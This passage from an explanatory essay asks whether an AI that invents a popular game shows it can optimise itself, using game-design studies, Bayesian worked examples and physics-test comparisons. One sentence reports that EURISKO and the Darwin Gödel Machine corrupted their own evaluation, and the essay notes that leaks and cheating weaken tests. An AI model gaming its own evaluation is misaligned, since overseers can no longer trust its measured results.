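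Blind play measures the design of the rules, which is only part of what makes a game popular. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) started from games in the Apple and Steam stores with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, which people helped to refine. Players rated the new versions only 52 out of 100 for fun on average, although other participants judged the mechanics very similar to the originals. The comparison with store ratings is rough, because people who review an app have usually chosen it, and participants had just two minutes with each new version. Still, it suggests that artwork, polish and having friends who play account for much of a popular game's appeal.

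Ying and colleagues also found that replacing the human players with AI models would be risky. The best of the seven models they tested, all from 2025, reached only 8.5 per cent of the median human score on the new versions. Players that weak would give a misleading impression of how a game feels to people. Newer models may play much better, but an evaluator also has to share people's weaknesses, since a game can be exciting because people overlook things.

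A year is long enough to find out whether anyone still wants to play the game, but it may be too short to test the game's depth, since players took longer than that to find the winning opening in Yavalath.

### What inventing games and self-optimisation have in common

Even a flawless test would measure only how well a system invents games. The more the abilities needed to invent games overlap with those needed for self-optimisation, the stronger the evidence a pass would provide that the system can optimise itself.

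| Requirement | Inventing a popular game | Self-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing something new | New rules | New code, training methods or exercises |
| Judging without a given score | Nearly always | When the existing measures no longer help |
| Noticing gaps | Seeing what familiar games lack | Seeing what the system's own methods lack |
| Knowing human taste | Essential | Unnecessary if the goal is speed or accuracy |
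| Using exact measurements | Useful mainly for rejecting broken games | Often enough to guide progress |
| Making later gains easier | Unnecessary | Essential if the improvement is to feed itself |

The upper three rows support the commenter's inference, and the lower three weaken it. Human taste probably makes the biggest difference. Albergotti reports that Hassabis designed games by picturing a child using them and imagining where the child might struggle and what would make the game fun. A program that invents popular games needs some other way to predict how players will respond, whereas one that speeds up calculations does not.

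A self-optimising system can also corrupt its own evaluation, as EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine did. A new game cannot change the opinions of the people who test it, so passing the game test would provide very little evidence about whether a system can avoid this.

### How far a pass should change your mind

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Under this rule, the strength of a test depends on how much more often one kind of system passes than the other. The numbers in this example are invented.

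In a hypothetical group of 200 AI systems, 100 are self-optimisers, meaning they could keep improving themselves without people choosing their targets. A system picked at random therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being a self-optimiser. If 50 of the self-optimisers and 25 of the other systems pass the game test, then 50 of the 75 systems that pass are self-optimisers, so a pass raises the probability to 67 per cent. Of the 125 that fail, 50 are self-optimisers, so a failure lowers it to 40 per cent.

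If people supply the rule language and the scoring, they have already done much of the difficult work for both self-optimisers and other systems. Suppose that 50 self-optimisers and 45 others now pass. A pass then raises the probability that a system is a self-optimiser to only 50/95, or 53 per cent, although the winning game might be just as good.

The same calculation works for the Einstein test. Suppose 2 per cent of self-optimisers and 0.1 per cent of the others can really derive general relativity. Then suppose that leaks allow a further 5 per cent of each group to pass from memory:

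| Test | Self-optimisers that pass | Others that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game test, system finds its own rules and standards | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |
| Game test, people supply both | 50% | 45% | 53% | 48% |
| Einstein test without leaks | 2% | 0.1% | 95% | Just under 50% |
| Einstein test with leaks | 7% | 5.1% | 58% | Just under 50% |

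Passing a very hard test is extremely informative if the system does so honestly, but a small chance of cheating removes most of that value. Failing such a test tells us almost nothing, as Musk's objection implies. Passing the game test is weaker evidence than passing a very hard test, but failing it is more informative.

A flawed test can also cause a failure. When researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests, they found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The other problems included ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. A game could likewise fail unfairly because of a confusing rulebook or a bad choice of players.

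Some people would start below 50 per cent. In his interview with Mind Matters News, Bringsjord says it is mathematically impossible for machines to build ever smarter machines. He argues that a machine at one level of computing power, in the mathematical sense, cannot create one at a higher level, so successive generations could only get faster. If you start from a probability of zero, no test result can change it.

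But the levels in this theorem concern what machines could compute with unlimited time. A chess program from the 1950s is on the same level as AlphaZero because both run on ordinary computers, so a system can improve enormously without leaving its level. Bringsjord also said that a machine could "absolutely not" turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, which chatbots now do routinely.

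### The case for the commenter

AI systems have become so good at solving problems people set that we would learn little from another such success about whether they could manage without people. According to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. The physicists at first marked several correct answers as wrong because their own solutions contained mistakes. But the problems required known methods, and the report says models are still worse at choosing an important problem or deciding when to change direction.

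Recent self-improving systems also relied on measures that people chose. To keep improving after those measures stop being useful, a system would have to find new ones, much as the inventor of a good game does.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, supports the commenter with a theoretical argument that language models lack a way to generate really new explanations. His example, summarised in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, is Einstein. AI models usually learn by comparing predictions with results and correcting the error, but Einstein had almost no error to correct because Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations extremely well. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had explained by a hidden planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a program designed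 only to reduce errors would also have added a planet.

He probably overstates how little Einstein had to go on. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, but special relativity rules out any influence faster than light. Einstein therefore knew by 1907 that two successful theories conflicted, and a program could look for such conflicts without new observations. It would still have to decide which conflict was worth years of work and which theory to change. The game test is a quick way to look for that kind of judgement, because players can respond to a new game within hours, while physicists may need years to assess a new theory.

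### The case against the commenter

A program that can invent games can't necessarily improve itself, and one that can improve itself can't necessarily invent games. Ludi invented the game Yavalath without getting better at inventing games, while AlphaZero taught itself to play at a superhuman level but never invented a game.

The comparison with chess also depends on the program. Bringsjord recalls that when Deep Blue had trouble keeping its king safe against Kasparov, its engineers consulted a chess master and added the missing knowledge by hand. Deep Blue's victory was therefore no evidence of self-optimisation, whereas AlphaZero did become strong through self-optimisation. How a program became good at a task is better evidence of self-optimisation than the kind of task it is.

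Dangerous or useful self-improvement might never require taste. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, would presumably have failed any test of game design. If such systems can improve themselves a great deal using only running times and exact scores, their failure to invent a popular game should not reassure anyone worried about runaway improvement.

Researchers could also use games to test self-optimisation more directly. They could let a system invent board games for several months and keep whatever it learns about rules, players and its own mistakes. They would then make two copies, reset one to its original state, and ask both to design card games, which neither has designed before, using the same computing power. If players who don't know which copy made which game clearly prefer the experienced copy's games, the system has become a better inventor through its own work. This comparison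 could detect self-optimisation even if none of the games became popular. A popular game alone would not be evidence of it, because a system that had learned nothing could also produce one.
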